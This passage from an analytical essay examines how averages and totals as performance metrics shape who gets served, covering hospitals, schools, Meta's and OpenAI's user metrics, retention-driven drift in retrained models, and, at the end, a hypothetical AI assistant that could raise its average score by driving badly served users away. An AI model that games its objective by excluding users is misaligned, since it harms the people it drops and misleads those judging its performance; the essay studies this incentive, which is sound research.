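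Husain, who works at a participating centre, thinks the penalties are too small to change centres that do not believe they can improve. The hospital association, by contrast, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the model could overburden staff and harm the quality of care. CMS replied that it would monitor performance closely and adjust the model if necessary.

In an article quoted in *Redesigning transplant and OPO center incentives* (2026), Chan and Roth raise a different concern, that IOTA does not cover organ procurement organisations, which have their own incentives. After Medicare began sorting these organisations into performance tiers in 2021, the weaker ones recovered more organs, but discards, reliance on higher-risk organs and the number of kidneys that went to patients out of turn also rose sharply. Chan and Roth would reward procurement organisations and transplant centres jointly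 for improving the health of the whole patient population, so the score would include people who never receive a transplant.

### Expensive doctors who leave

Accountable care organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that receive a bonus if Medicare spends less than expected on their patients and the quality of care is good enough. Nearly 500 of these organisations care for about 11 million people in the Shared Savings Program, Medicare's largest such scheme (Srivastava, Shay and colleagues, 2026, *Accountable Care Organization Efficiency on Entry and Shared Savings Bonuses*). The main score is spending per patient, so an organisation can look more efficient by losing expensive patients or the doctors who treat them.

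In 2019 Markovitz and colleagues tested for this in *Performance in the Medicare Shared Savings Program After Accounting for Nonrandom Exit*, using Medicare data from 2008 to 2014 on a 20% sample of patients. A conventional comparison, adjusted for patient differences and trends over time, suggested that the programme saved $118 per patient per quarter. To depend less on which doctors stayed, they then made a second estimate using only variation in the share of nearby doctors in the programme. That share helps to predict whether a patient's own doctor belongs to the programme, but should not otherwise affect what the patient costs. In this second estimate the saving disappeared, and spending was $5 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from $51 lower to $62 higher.

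They also looked at hip fractures, which the programme had little chance of preventing. The conventional method implied that the programme had reduced them, which suggests that the method was comparing different kinds of patients. The second method showed no such effect. Doctors leaving the programme could account for some of the difference. Doctors at the 99th percentile of patient cost had a 30.4% chance of leaving, compared with 13.8% for those in the middle.

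This is good evidence of a change in composition, but it does not show that organisations pushed anyone out, since doctors with expensive patients may have left for their own reasons. *Savings or Selection?* (McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence that changes in the patient population explained the savings that earlier evaluations had reported up to 2015, or that organisations had systematically manipulated their membership to earn bonuses. The interval in the 2019 study is also wide enough to include a modest saving.

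Joining the programme is voluntary, so its spending targets can also affect which organisations take part. Medicare at first based each organisation's target on its own past spending, which made joining most attractive to organisations with plenty of waste to cut. Srivastava and colleagues studied 402 organisations that stayed for at least four years. In the fourth year, 59% of the organisations that had started out least efficient earned a bonus, compared with 32% of those that had started out most efficient. A 2017 reform that took regional spending into account did not clearly narrow the gap.

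### Surgeons with published death rates

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The rates were adjusted for patients' risk, but surgeons may know things about a patient's condition that the adjustment misses. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) examined the effect of these report cards by comparing elderly Medicare patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared.

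The report cards could change who had surgery, so looking only at surgical patients would have been misleading. The researchers therefore also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group surgeons could not select. They measured how ill patients had been by the amount of hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

After the report cards were published, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to the other states. The number of operations rose, so surgeons had not simply become reluctant to operate. Among all heart attack patients, costs rose and the sicker ones had worse outcomes. Sicker patients also became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, and this better matching of patients to hospitals may have been a benefit of the report cards.

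The comparison with other states makes a general trend in heart surgery an unlikely explanation, although something else specific to those two states could have contributed. This pattern would be expected if surgeons were avoiding risky patients, but the data do not include the reason any individual patient went without surgery. However, an earlier study of New York, published by Peterson and colleagues in 1998, found no sign that elderly patients had lost access to bypass surgery or had to leave the state for it. It also found that death rates after surgery fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole. The two studies could both be right, because the total number of operations can grow while the sickest patients get a smaller share of them.

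### Suspensions at test time

A school can keep a weak pupil out of its average test score by making sure the pupil is absent on test day, for example through a suspension. David Figlio looked for this in *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), using records from several Florida school districts in the four years around the introduction of high-stakes tests. Low-scoring pupils might get longer suspensions just because they behave worse, so Figlio compared pupils involved in the same incident. He used 41,803 incidents in which the school suspended two pupils and both had a test score from the year before.

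Schools gave the lower-scoring pupil the harsher punishment all year, which could reflect prejudice or a worse disciplinary record. But the gap grew substantially around the time of the tests, and only in the school years whose tests counted towards the school's rating. If teachers had been more tense at that time of year, or weak pupils more disruptive, the gap should have grown in the other years too.

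Of the field studies here, this one comes closest to showing deliberate exclusion, because it compares how the same school treated two pupils over the same incident. Even so, it cannot show that a head teacher planned it. Staff might have lost patience sooner with pupils who were likely to do badly, without thinking about the average. The effect on the school's results would be the same, and a suspended pupil who missed the test could be back in class the following week.

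## Platforms and chatbots judged by users and engagement

Hospitals and schools usually publish averages, while internet companies more often publish totals of users, hours or revenue. A company can raise these totals by recruiting users, keeping the ones it has, or increasing the hours or revenue it gets from each one.

### Splitting a total into people and amounts

Each of the common totals splits into a number of people and an average amount per person:

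| Total | Number of people | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily active users | People who use the product during the month | Share of days on which each uses it |
| Total time spent | Daily users | Minutes each spends |
| Revenue | Daily users | Revenue from each |

If a million people each open an app on 15 days out of 30, it averages 500,000 daily users. Recruiting another million people who each open it on three days adds 100,000 to that average. Each user is counted once per day, whether they stay for a minute or five hours.

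The period over which users are counted also matters. Someone who opens the app once a week adds one to the number of weekly users but only a seventh to the average number of daily users. A daily target therefore gives a company more reason than a weekly one to turn occasional use into a habit.

In its securities filings, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, treats daily active people and average revenue per person as key metrics. For the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 4% more daily active people than a year earlier and 33% more revenue. It showed 19% more adverts, or about 14% more per person, and the average price of an advert rose by 12%. Multiplying the growth in people, adverts per person and price gives the rise in revenue (1.04 × 1.14 × 1.12 = 1.33), so having more users accounted for only a small part of it.

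Meta (2026) counted 3.6 billion daily users by June, over 40% of the world's population. The people it could still recruit include those with poor internet access and children just becoming old enough to join.

### Young users in the Meta lawsuits

In several lawsuits, US states and families have accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by young people. Meta denies this. The cases have made many internal documents public, mostly ones chosen by Meta's opponents.

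In June 2026 a federal judge refused Meta's request to decide the states' case without a trial. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says that Meta must maintain or increase its users and their engagement to keep generating revenue. It cites company goals that included a 12% increase in time spent and described US teenagers as "key", and internal research in which people who joined Facebook young, particularly "tweens" of about 10 to 12, were more likely to stay. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the states, so these are not findings against Meta.

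Other documents came out in testimony and at trial:

- A 2016 email described "teen time spent" as the overall company goal for Instagram, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*.
- In a 2018 document, staff wrote that to win big with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Instagram's minimum age is 13.
- A 2020 document showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, as Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) recounts.
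- A 2022 list of "milestones" projected that average daily time on Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed in a deposition that time spent had been a major goal but said that the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, reports that when lawyers produced the later milestones, Zuckerberg answered that these were expectations and not goals. Staff who see a published projection for minutes per day could easily treat it as a target, even if the distinction is real.

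Zuckerberg also estimated that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that it makes less money from them than from any other age group. The opposing lawyer replied that people who join young tend to stay longer (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of ‘addiction’ to describe smartphones*).

Both sides can be right, because a teenager's value to the company depends on the period over which it adds up revenue. Suppose a teenager brings in $5 a year from 13 to 17 and has a 50% chance of staying, in which case they bring in $50 a year for ten more years. The expected total is $25 + $250, or $275, with less than a tenth of it coming from the teenage years. These figures are invented, but an expert witness in New Mexico testified that Meta had put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at about $270,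 according to Swift (2026).

The example also shows why a company might show teenagers fewer adverts. Dropping adverts for them altogether would cost the company $25 per teenager. If that raised their chance of staying into adulthood by more than five percentage points, the company would make more money overall. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites Meta documents that discuss the idea that showing teenagers fewer adverts, rather than none, would increase their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth".

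Zuckerberg's main defence was that harming users would be bad business, since people who have a bad experience have no reason to keep using the product. One of Meta's presentations partly supports this. In 2023 its researchers found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. A total objective discourages harm that makes people leave, but not harm that they fail to notice or put up with, and 56% of the teenagers surveyed said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media.

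In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, and awarded her $6 million. In August, a week into the states' trial, Meta agreed to settle with more than 50 attorneys general, and the judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026) reports that Meta admitted no liability. Other accounts put the maximum payment above $16.7 billion, up to Meta's own figure of about $18 billion.

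The settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also do more to find and remove children under 13. The time limits cap how much each teenager can add to total time, but Meta is still rewarded for having more teenagers, although the age checks should make it harder to recruit the youngest.

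### What OpenAI counts

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a statement from August 2025, OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It cared more about whether people did what they came to do, and added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also said it paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

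Dropping time spent as a measure removes a reason to prolong conversations. Counting return visits still rewards habit, and people may come back for reasons other than usefulness. In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that an earlier update, since withdrawn, had made the model too agreeable, and that one of its models had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. It promised better detection of distress and introduced reminders to take a break.

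In October 2025, OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" over competition and aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo. The company had also hoped to reach a billion users by then. It reached a billion in July 2026, according to 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*.

凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) reports, from a memo seen by Bloomberg, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 that the number of users would no longer be its most important metric. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and will now focus on "time-discounted revenue", which adds up expected future revenue but gives less weight to later revenue. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 next year counts as $100 now.

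Brockman called weekly users a proxy that is still a step away from revenue. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion of them, of whom 100 million pay for a subscription. The other 1.1 billion count as much as subscribers towards weekly users, but they add to revenue only if they see adverts, start paying or bring in money some other way. OpenAI therefore has less reason under the new metric to recruit people who will never bring in revenue. A person familiar with the plans said the company still intends to increase its weekly users.

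Discounted revenue could also reward recruiting people young, as in the Meta example, since it includes money they would bring in as adults. Brockman's memo probably limits that incentive, because it tells staff to look only about six months ahead on most projects.

None of these statements shows what score OpenAI uses to train its models. A company can have a target for users without training its chatbot to pursue it, although managers may still use the target to choose between versions of the chatbot.

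### Did more membership mean more welfare?

If people benefit from a platform in proportion to how much they use it, total use is a reasonable measure of its value. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* by paying people to leave Facebook. They asked 2,743 US users how much they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. They then randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102 and paid them that sum to deactivate in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

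People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news and became less polarised on political issues. Their self-reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Each person who left reduced the total time spent on Facebook by about 28 hours and became, if anything, slightly happier. Many used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

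This is good evidence that total time was a poor measure of welfare for these users. It is weaker evidence about the 39% who wanted more than $102, whom Facebook may have helped most. Participants also knew they had left, and might have reported feeling better because they expected to. People had asked for substantial sums to give Facebook up, which suggests they valued something the mood questions did not capture.

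A larger 2025 study by some of the same researchers found similar effects. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The figure for Instagram was 0.041.

Meta started its own study in 2019. According to Particle.news' *Unsealed Filing Alleges Meta Hid Evidence of Youth Harms*, the plaintiffs in one lawsuit say the company halted it after people in a pilot who paused Facebook reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta spokesman Andy Stone has said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed.

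In these experiments, one person left while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* what people would want if everybody left together. They gave more than 1,000 US college students a series of choices that had a chance of taking effect. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed on. They then said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participating students at their university, including themselves, deactivate.

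| Average amount for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user would need this much to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| A user would pay this much for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| A non-user would pay this much for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

Together, the first two rows show how much the platform harms someone who doesn't use it. The average TikTok user is $28 worse off than if nobody used it, and leaving alone would make them another $59 worse off. They would therefore be $87 worse off leaving alone than if everyone left. For Instagram the figure is $57.

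This answers Zuckerberg's question about why people would keep using a product that makes them unhappy. They may stay because being the only one to leave would be worse, even if they would prefer the platform not to exist. When Meta settled with the states, it made a related point in calling on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules, saying that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another" (Meta, 2026). About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on both companies adopting the rules and paying a matching amount. Meta has a commercial interest in limits on its rivals, but its argument is sound, because a shared limit would leave fewer teenagers feeling that they are the only ones missing out.

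The outside-option test, which measures whether people do better with a service than without it, can also give the wrong result when a service grows. Suppose that 80 out of 100 students use TikTok and that the average amounts apply to them. Each user gains $59 compared with leaving alone, so the test shows a total benefit of $4,720. But compared with a world without TikTok, the users lose $2,240 in total and the 20 non-users lose $1,340. The platform makes the group $3,580 worse off even though every measure of its membership looks good. To avoid this mistake, the test has to compare people's welfare with what it would be if nobody had the service.

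The dollar amounts deserve some caution. It is hard to imagine a whole university leaving TikTok, and a student might enjoy a month's break without wanting the app gone for good. College students also have unusually close social networks, so other people may feel less pressure to join. Still, the students' answers show that a large number of willing users doesn't prove that a platform makes them better off.

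### When a total shuts people out

No one adds a negative number of users or hours, so losing someone never raises those totals unless that person puts others off. But total profit can rise when a company loses a customer who costs more to serve than they bring in. Suppose an insurer receives $6,000 a year for each of three members, whose care costs $2,000, $5,000 and $14,000. Losing the third member would turn a $3,000 loss into a $5,000 profit.

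| Member's yearly cost | Profit from this member |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 | $1,000 |
| $14,000 | −$8,000 |

The insurer loses $3,000 with all three members but would make $5,000 without the third. It would most like to lose the member who most needs insurance. Even if the law forbids it to refuse anyone, it can serve expensive people badly and hope they choose another insurer.

Kuziemko, Meckel and Rossin-Slater (2018) looked for this in *Does Managed Care Widen Infant Health Disparities?*, a study of births under Medicaid in Texas. The state switched, county by county, from paying doctors and hospitals for each treatment to paying competing private plans a fixed sum per member. Black infants cost more to care for on average than Hispanic infants, so a plan would gain by attracting Hispanic mothers and losing Black mothers before their next pregnancy.

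After the switch, the death rate among Black infants rose by 15% and premature births rose by 7%. Among Hispanic infants, the death rate fell by 22% and premature births fell by 7%. The staggered timing makes it less likely that a statewide trend explains the difference. The results fit the theory that plans gave better care to the people they wanted to keep, but the study didn't observe the plans' decisions. The plans' doctors and clinics might have suited one group better than the other.

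A chatbot company could have a similar incentive, because every answer uses computing power. According to Brockman's memo, OpenAI can put more of its computing power towards earning revenue if it uses that power more efficiently. If computing power is scarce, heavy use by someone who pays nothing may displace a paying customer. The company would then be like a service with a fixed number of places, where someone can be the first to lose their place even if they add a little to the total.

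### The case for totals

The best argument for using a total is that it rewards a service for reaching people who would lower its average. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue was $60.8 billion, or about $17 per daily user. If it had reached another 400 million daily users who brought in $2 each, its revenue would have been $0.8 billion higher and its daily users 11% more numerous, but its revenue per user would have fallen to about $15.40, and the company would have seemed to do worse if judged only by that average.

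The same applies when people lose access. Meta attributed a slight fall in its daily users in early 2026 to internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia. The people affected probably brought in less revenue than the average user, so losing them would have slightly raised revenue per person even as it lowered the number of users. Medicare also relies on this feature of totals when it pays for transplant numbers, because a sicker patient adds as much to the number as a healthier one.

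A total objective does not favour people with little access, though. Suppose a health coach has 900,000 users with an average well-being of 7, and its owner is considering two expansions that would each add 100,000 users.

| | Area with few doctors | Wealthy city |
|---|---|---|
| New users' well-being with the coach | 4 | 8 |
| Their well-being without it | 1 | 7.5 |
| New average over all users | 6.7 | 7.1 |
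| Added to the number of users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Added to the sum of well-being scores | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Real gain in well-being | 300,000 | 50,000 |

The average rewards expanding only in the wealthy city, while both totals reward expanding in both places. If there is money for only one expansion, the sum rewards choosing the wealthy city, just as it rewarded choosing the applicant with less to gain when the coach could take only one more person. The coach would do six times as much good in the area with few doctors, but the number of users is the same either way.

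In practice the owner might choose whichever group is cheaper to recruit, and people with old phones and slow connections are seldom the cheapest. It also matters which total the owner tries to increase. TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* reports that when OpenAI was under pressure from Google in late 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the aim was to "continue growing, and expand access around the world". Growth and wider access fit together well if the company counts users, because a farmer who asks ChatGPT one question a week adds as much to the number of weekly users as a subscriber does, but the farmer adds almost nothing to revenue.

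## Learning systems that lose users without aiming to

A service can also lose a group of users even when nothing rewards it for losing them. Developers often retrain a model on data from its current users. If the model serves a small group badly and some of that group leave, the next model has less of their data and may serve the rest even worse. We can call this *drift*. It changes who is served, as a membership incentive does, but through lost training data rather than a reward.

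### How a small group gets smaller

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this loop. They call its starting point *representation disparity*, meaning that the average loss is low but a small group has a high loss. *Loss* is a measure of how badly the model serves someone. One of their examples is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. The loop has four steps:

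1. Training minimises the average loss over current users, so a small group has little influence on the model.
2. The group gets worse service than everyone else.
3. More of its members leave.
4. The next round of training gives the group even less weight.

For each group, the number of users in the next round is:

N′ = N × ν(R) + b

Here N is the group's current size, R is its average loss, b is the number of newcomers, and ν(R) is the share of members who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

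Their simplest numerical example has two groups and a model that must pick one number for everybody. Suppose that number is a bedtime that a basic health coach suggests to all its users. Early sleepers do best at 10 pm and late sleepers at midnight. A person's loss is the square of the gap in hours between the suggestion and their best bedtime, and the share who stay each month is e^(−loss). The bedtime with the lowest average loss is then the mean of the users' best bedtimes.

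| Early sleepers' share | Suggested bedtime | Loss, early | Loss, late | Average loss | Early who stay | Late who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 60% | 10:48 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 53% | 24% |
| 80% | 10:24 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 85% | 8% |
| 95% | 10:06 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.19 | 99% | 3% |

If equal numbers of each kind join every month, any lead for the early sleepers tends to grow, and the coach moves down the table. Eventually, nearly all the late sleepers are people who have just joined and will soon leave, and the average loss has fallen by more than four fifths.

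### Why an even split may not last

The coach could stay at 11 pm for ever if the two groups were always exactly equal, but a small chance difference can upset the balance. Hashimoto and colleagues work out when this happens. For k groups of equal size and equal loss R, the balance is unstable if:

S > k × (1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

S measures how strongly a small change in the groups' shares affects their losses, and |ν′(R)| measures how quickly the share of users who stay falls as the loss rises. In the bedtime example, S is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable, and a small gap between the two groups grows by about 10% a month.

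Impatient users can make this better. If the share who stay were e^(−2 × loss), only 14% of each group would stay at 11 pm, and the right-hand side would be about 6.4. The balance would hold, because most users in any month would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers.

If the loss were the gap in hours instead of its square, the best single bedtime would jump to 10 pm as soon as early sleepers had a majority of one. Then no pattern of users staying and leaving could keep the groups balanced.

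### The autocomplete experiment

To test the idea with people, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets. They varied the share of tweets in African-American English from 10% to 90%, with the rest in Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, each used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system. The researchers used 1,000 of these responses to simulate how each group would grow or shrink.

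The study compared ordinary training with *distributionally robust optimisation*, which gives extra weight to the people with the highest losses. This method doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, only roughly how small the smallest group might be. In the simulation, it raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85. The other group's results were slightly worse than under ordinary training. One drawback is that the method can also give extra weight to people with faulty data, because their losses are high too.

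The satisfaction scores came from real people, but the departures were simulated. The experiment assigned each worker a dialect, which may not have been their own. It is also easier to say you would give up an autocomplete system than to find another one.

There is some direct evidence that poor service makes people use an assistant less. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, studied about 14,000 smartphone users of a voice assistant. People were less likely to use the assistant again after an unhelpful reply. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and was no longer significant after about a week. The researchers adjusted for the type of request and earlier use but did not randomise the replies. They also found that new users who dropped out had worded their requests more unusually than those who stayed.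 That fits the loop, although a single bad reply seems to have only a small effect.

### Fairness rules that equalise the wrong thing

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that requiring a model to treat groups equally can fail to stop one group's share of users from shrinking. The paper uses the same retention equation for two groups and assumes that when one group's share rises, the best decision shifts in its favour. Under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling towards a limit.

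If the people of each kind stay the same over time, the long-run ratio of the groups' sizes is:

N₁ / N₂ = (b₁ / b₂) × (1 − s₂) / (1 − s₁)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the numbers of newcomers to the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares who stay in each round. If equal numbers join, and 90% of the first group stay but only 80% of the second, the first group ends up twice as large. If 95% of the first group stay instead, it ends up four times as large.

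Zhang and colleagues tried three common rules: using the same cut-off score for both groups, giving both the same rate of positive decisions, and giving both the same rate of false positives. All three can let the disparity grow, because they do not equalise whatever makes people leave. Suppose 10% of a coach's older users and 2% of its younger ones have an irregular heartbeat, and a rule requires the coach to warn 10% of each group. The coach could warn the older users without any errors, but at least 8% of the younger ones would get a false warning. If errors drive people away, the younger group will shrink even though both groups are warned at the same rate.

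A rule that equalises the groups' losses works when people leave because their losses are high. In the bedtime example, the rule suggests 11 pm however many early sleepers there are, and the groups gradually return to equal size. It might not work for a lender whose applicants leave because of rejections rather than errors. The owner has to know why people leave, but the people who could explain have often gone. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial data and on census records, but the census records contain no departures, so they had to assume how people would react.

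### When users can choose another service

So far, people who leave the coach have had nowhere else to go. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) model groups of users that divide their time among several services. Each group shifts towards the services with a lower loss for it, and each service retrains on its current users.

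Suppose two bedtime coaches both suggest 11 pm to the same mix of people. If one attracts slightly more early sleepers, it moves its suggestion earlier and attracts more of them, while the other coach moves later. They end up at 10 pm and midnight, and everyone's loss is zero. Each coach has lost half the kinds of people it used to serve, but nobody is worse off. So whether drift harms people depends on their outside options.

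Dean and colleagues prove that the total loss over all groups and services never rises in their model. Except in special cases, an outcome is stable only if each group uses a single service. They also simulated three services that predict commuting times for six racial groups in California. The groups ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population, and they again sorted themselves among the services.

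But the total loss can fall while some groups' losses rise, as happened in another simulation when the researchers added more services. A very small group can also get bad service everywhere, because it has too little weight to change any of the models.

Specialisation can make it hard for a service to win people back. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service can end up with zero loss on its own users while its loss over the whole population is arbitrarily high. The coach that suggests 10 pm has a loss of 0 among its own users, but would average 2 if it served everyone. It has no data from late sleepers, so it cannot learn what they need. Narang and colleagues suggest that it could query other services' models, and show that this works if those models are good enough, for example if one is a known market leader.

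### When a niche audience leaves entirely

In the retention equation, newcomers keep a badly served group from disappearing. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender without that protection. It has two classes of users, one that likes popular items and one that likes niche items, and it must guess each visitor's class from their features. A correct guess makes people of the visitor's class more likely to visit in future, and a wrong guess makes them less likely. A class therefore grows if the recommender guesses right for it more than half the time, and otherwise shrinks.

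The recommender adjusts to its current visitors much faster than their visiting habits change. If the two classes have overlapping features, the niche class shrinks whenever the popular class makes up more than a certain share p* of all users. Their formula can be rearranged as:

p* = 1 / (1 + r × c)

Here r is how often a popular-class user visits compared with a niche-class user, and c measures how much the features of the two classes overlap. If c is 0.5 and both classes visit equally often, p* is 67%. If popular-class users start visiting twice as often as niche-class users and c stays the same, p* falls to 50%. A service with 60% popular-class users could therefore keep both classes at first and later begin to lose the niche one. The niche class leaves entirely only if a second condition also holds, which stops the threshold from rising again as the class shrinks.

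One of their simulations shows such a reversal. The popular class made up half of all users and the threshold began at about 53%, so both classes visited more often. But the popular class's visits grew faster, the threshold fell just below 50%, and the niche class eventually left.

If the two classes' average features point in clearly opposite directions, the recommender can tell them apart and keeps both, whatever their shares. If their features overlap, it can still keep both, but under stricter conditions, which include the popular class's share being within a certain range. The two classes can never both disappear, because the fitted recommender cannot be worse than a random guess for both.

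Shashidhar and colleagues then analyzed about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform, counting users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who listened mainly to niche music left, compared with about a quarter of those who preferred popular music. When the researchers fitted their model to the data, it met the conditions for losing the niche listeners, and those listeners left in a simulation.

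The difference in departures is real and large, but retraining may not have caused it. People with unusual tastes might leave because the catalogue lacks their music, or because they enjoy trying other services. The whole niche class left only in the simulation, which assumes that wrong guesses drive people away.

### Drift without an incentive

In all these studies, the learner fits its current users and does not account for how its choice will affect who comes back. The results do not show a model trying to exclude anyone, and they could not have, because the researchers did not include a learner designed to exclude users.

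A formula from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, makes the difference precise. The loss after releasing a new model splits into two parts:

loss on future users = loss on current users + change in loss because the users change

Ordinary training on existing data lowers only the first part. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls this learning, and calls using the second part steering. Suppose 1,000 early and 1,000 late sleepers join the bedtime coach each month. If the coach suggests 11 pm, its user base settles at 1,582 of each. The coach could then keep suggesting 11 pm or switch to 10:30.

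| | 11 pm | 10:30 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on current users | 1 | 1.25 |
| Change because the users change | 0 | −0.31 |
| Average loss on next month's users | 1 | 0.94 |

Switching to 10:30 would make the service worse for its current users on average, but it would drive away so many late sleepers that next month's average would be better, so the average does create a membership incentive. Ordinary training still results in 11 pm, because it compares only the figures in the first row. It moves the bedtime earlier only if early sleepers already outnumber late ones. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that recommenders typically learn from past interactions in this way, and that reinforcement learning, which can take later effects into account, is not yet widely used for them. Some learners can exploit changes in their user base, but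 the retention loop can occur without one.

Training on a sum instead of an average would not stop the drift, because each round of training uses a fixed set of users, and for a fixed set the same model is best under both objectives. A total over future users would create different incentives, including a reward for having no users when the total measures something bad, but ordinary training would not optimize for those either.

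Drift can also lower the average, which a learner optimizing the average would act to prevent. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) gives an example of a recommender with two segments of users. A new algorithm lowers recommendation quality from 0.75 to 0.70 for the larger segment and raises it from 0.25 to 0.44 for the smaller one. Average quality rises at first, from 0.625 to 0.637. But more of the smaller segment now stay and fewer of the larger one do, so the average eventually falls to 0.611, and the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users.

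### What the average leaves out

Ma's example also shows how a short test can mislead. A test in the first period would show better average quality and fewer departures. The number of users would stay above its old level until the seventh period, and by then the developer would probably have adopted the new algorithm.

Surveys of current users have a similar problem. Xiu and colleagues calculate that if 60% of users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to be active in the next period, a survey of active users would show 68% satisfaction. The gap they measured after a single unhelpful reply was much smaller, at 3.2 points, and would raise the survey result only to about 61%. The bias could build up if the same people keep getting bad replies.

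An owner who looks only at current users may even think a fix has made the system worse. When 80% of the bedtime coach's users are early sleepers, moving the suggestion from 10:24 back to 11 pm raises the average loss from 0.64 to 1. The average does not fall later, because the late sleepers who now stay also have a loss of 1.

Scoring everyone in their first month, including those who then quit, would be a better measure. Equal numbers of early and late sleepers join, so their average loss is 1 if the coach suggests 11 pm and 1.36 if it suggests 10:24, which makes the repair an improvement. But this works only while late sleepers keep joining. If they hear that the coach doesn't suit them and stop joining, they will be missing from the first-month scores too.

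## Which incentive an AI optimizer would acquire

Suppose an AI assistant has 100 users. The 80 people it serves well score 8 and the other 20 score 3, so the average is 7 and the total is 700. The system that runs the assistant could change these numbers in three ways:

| Action | Users | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 7 | 700 |
| Help the 20, raising each by two points | 100 | 7.4 | 740 |
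| Drive the 20 away | 80 | 8 | 640 |
| Recruit 50 people who score 1 | 150 | 5 | 750 |

The average is highest if the system drives the 20 people away, and the total is highest if it recruits the 50. Neither objective ranks helping first, although only helping improves the service for existing users.

If the system can combine these actions, the sum gives a better result than the average. Helping the 20 and recruiting the 50 would bring the total to 790, so a system maximising the sum would do both. Under the average, the system would have nobody left to help once the 20 had gone.

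The admission tests imply what each objective rewards, but a trained system will pursue those rewards only if its training lets it discover them.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to act on it more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually acts on it more often than chance.

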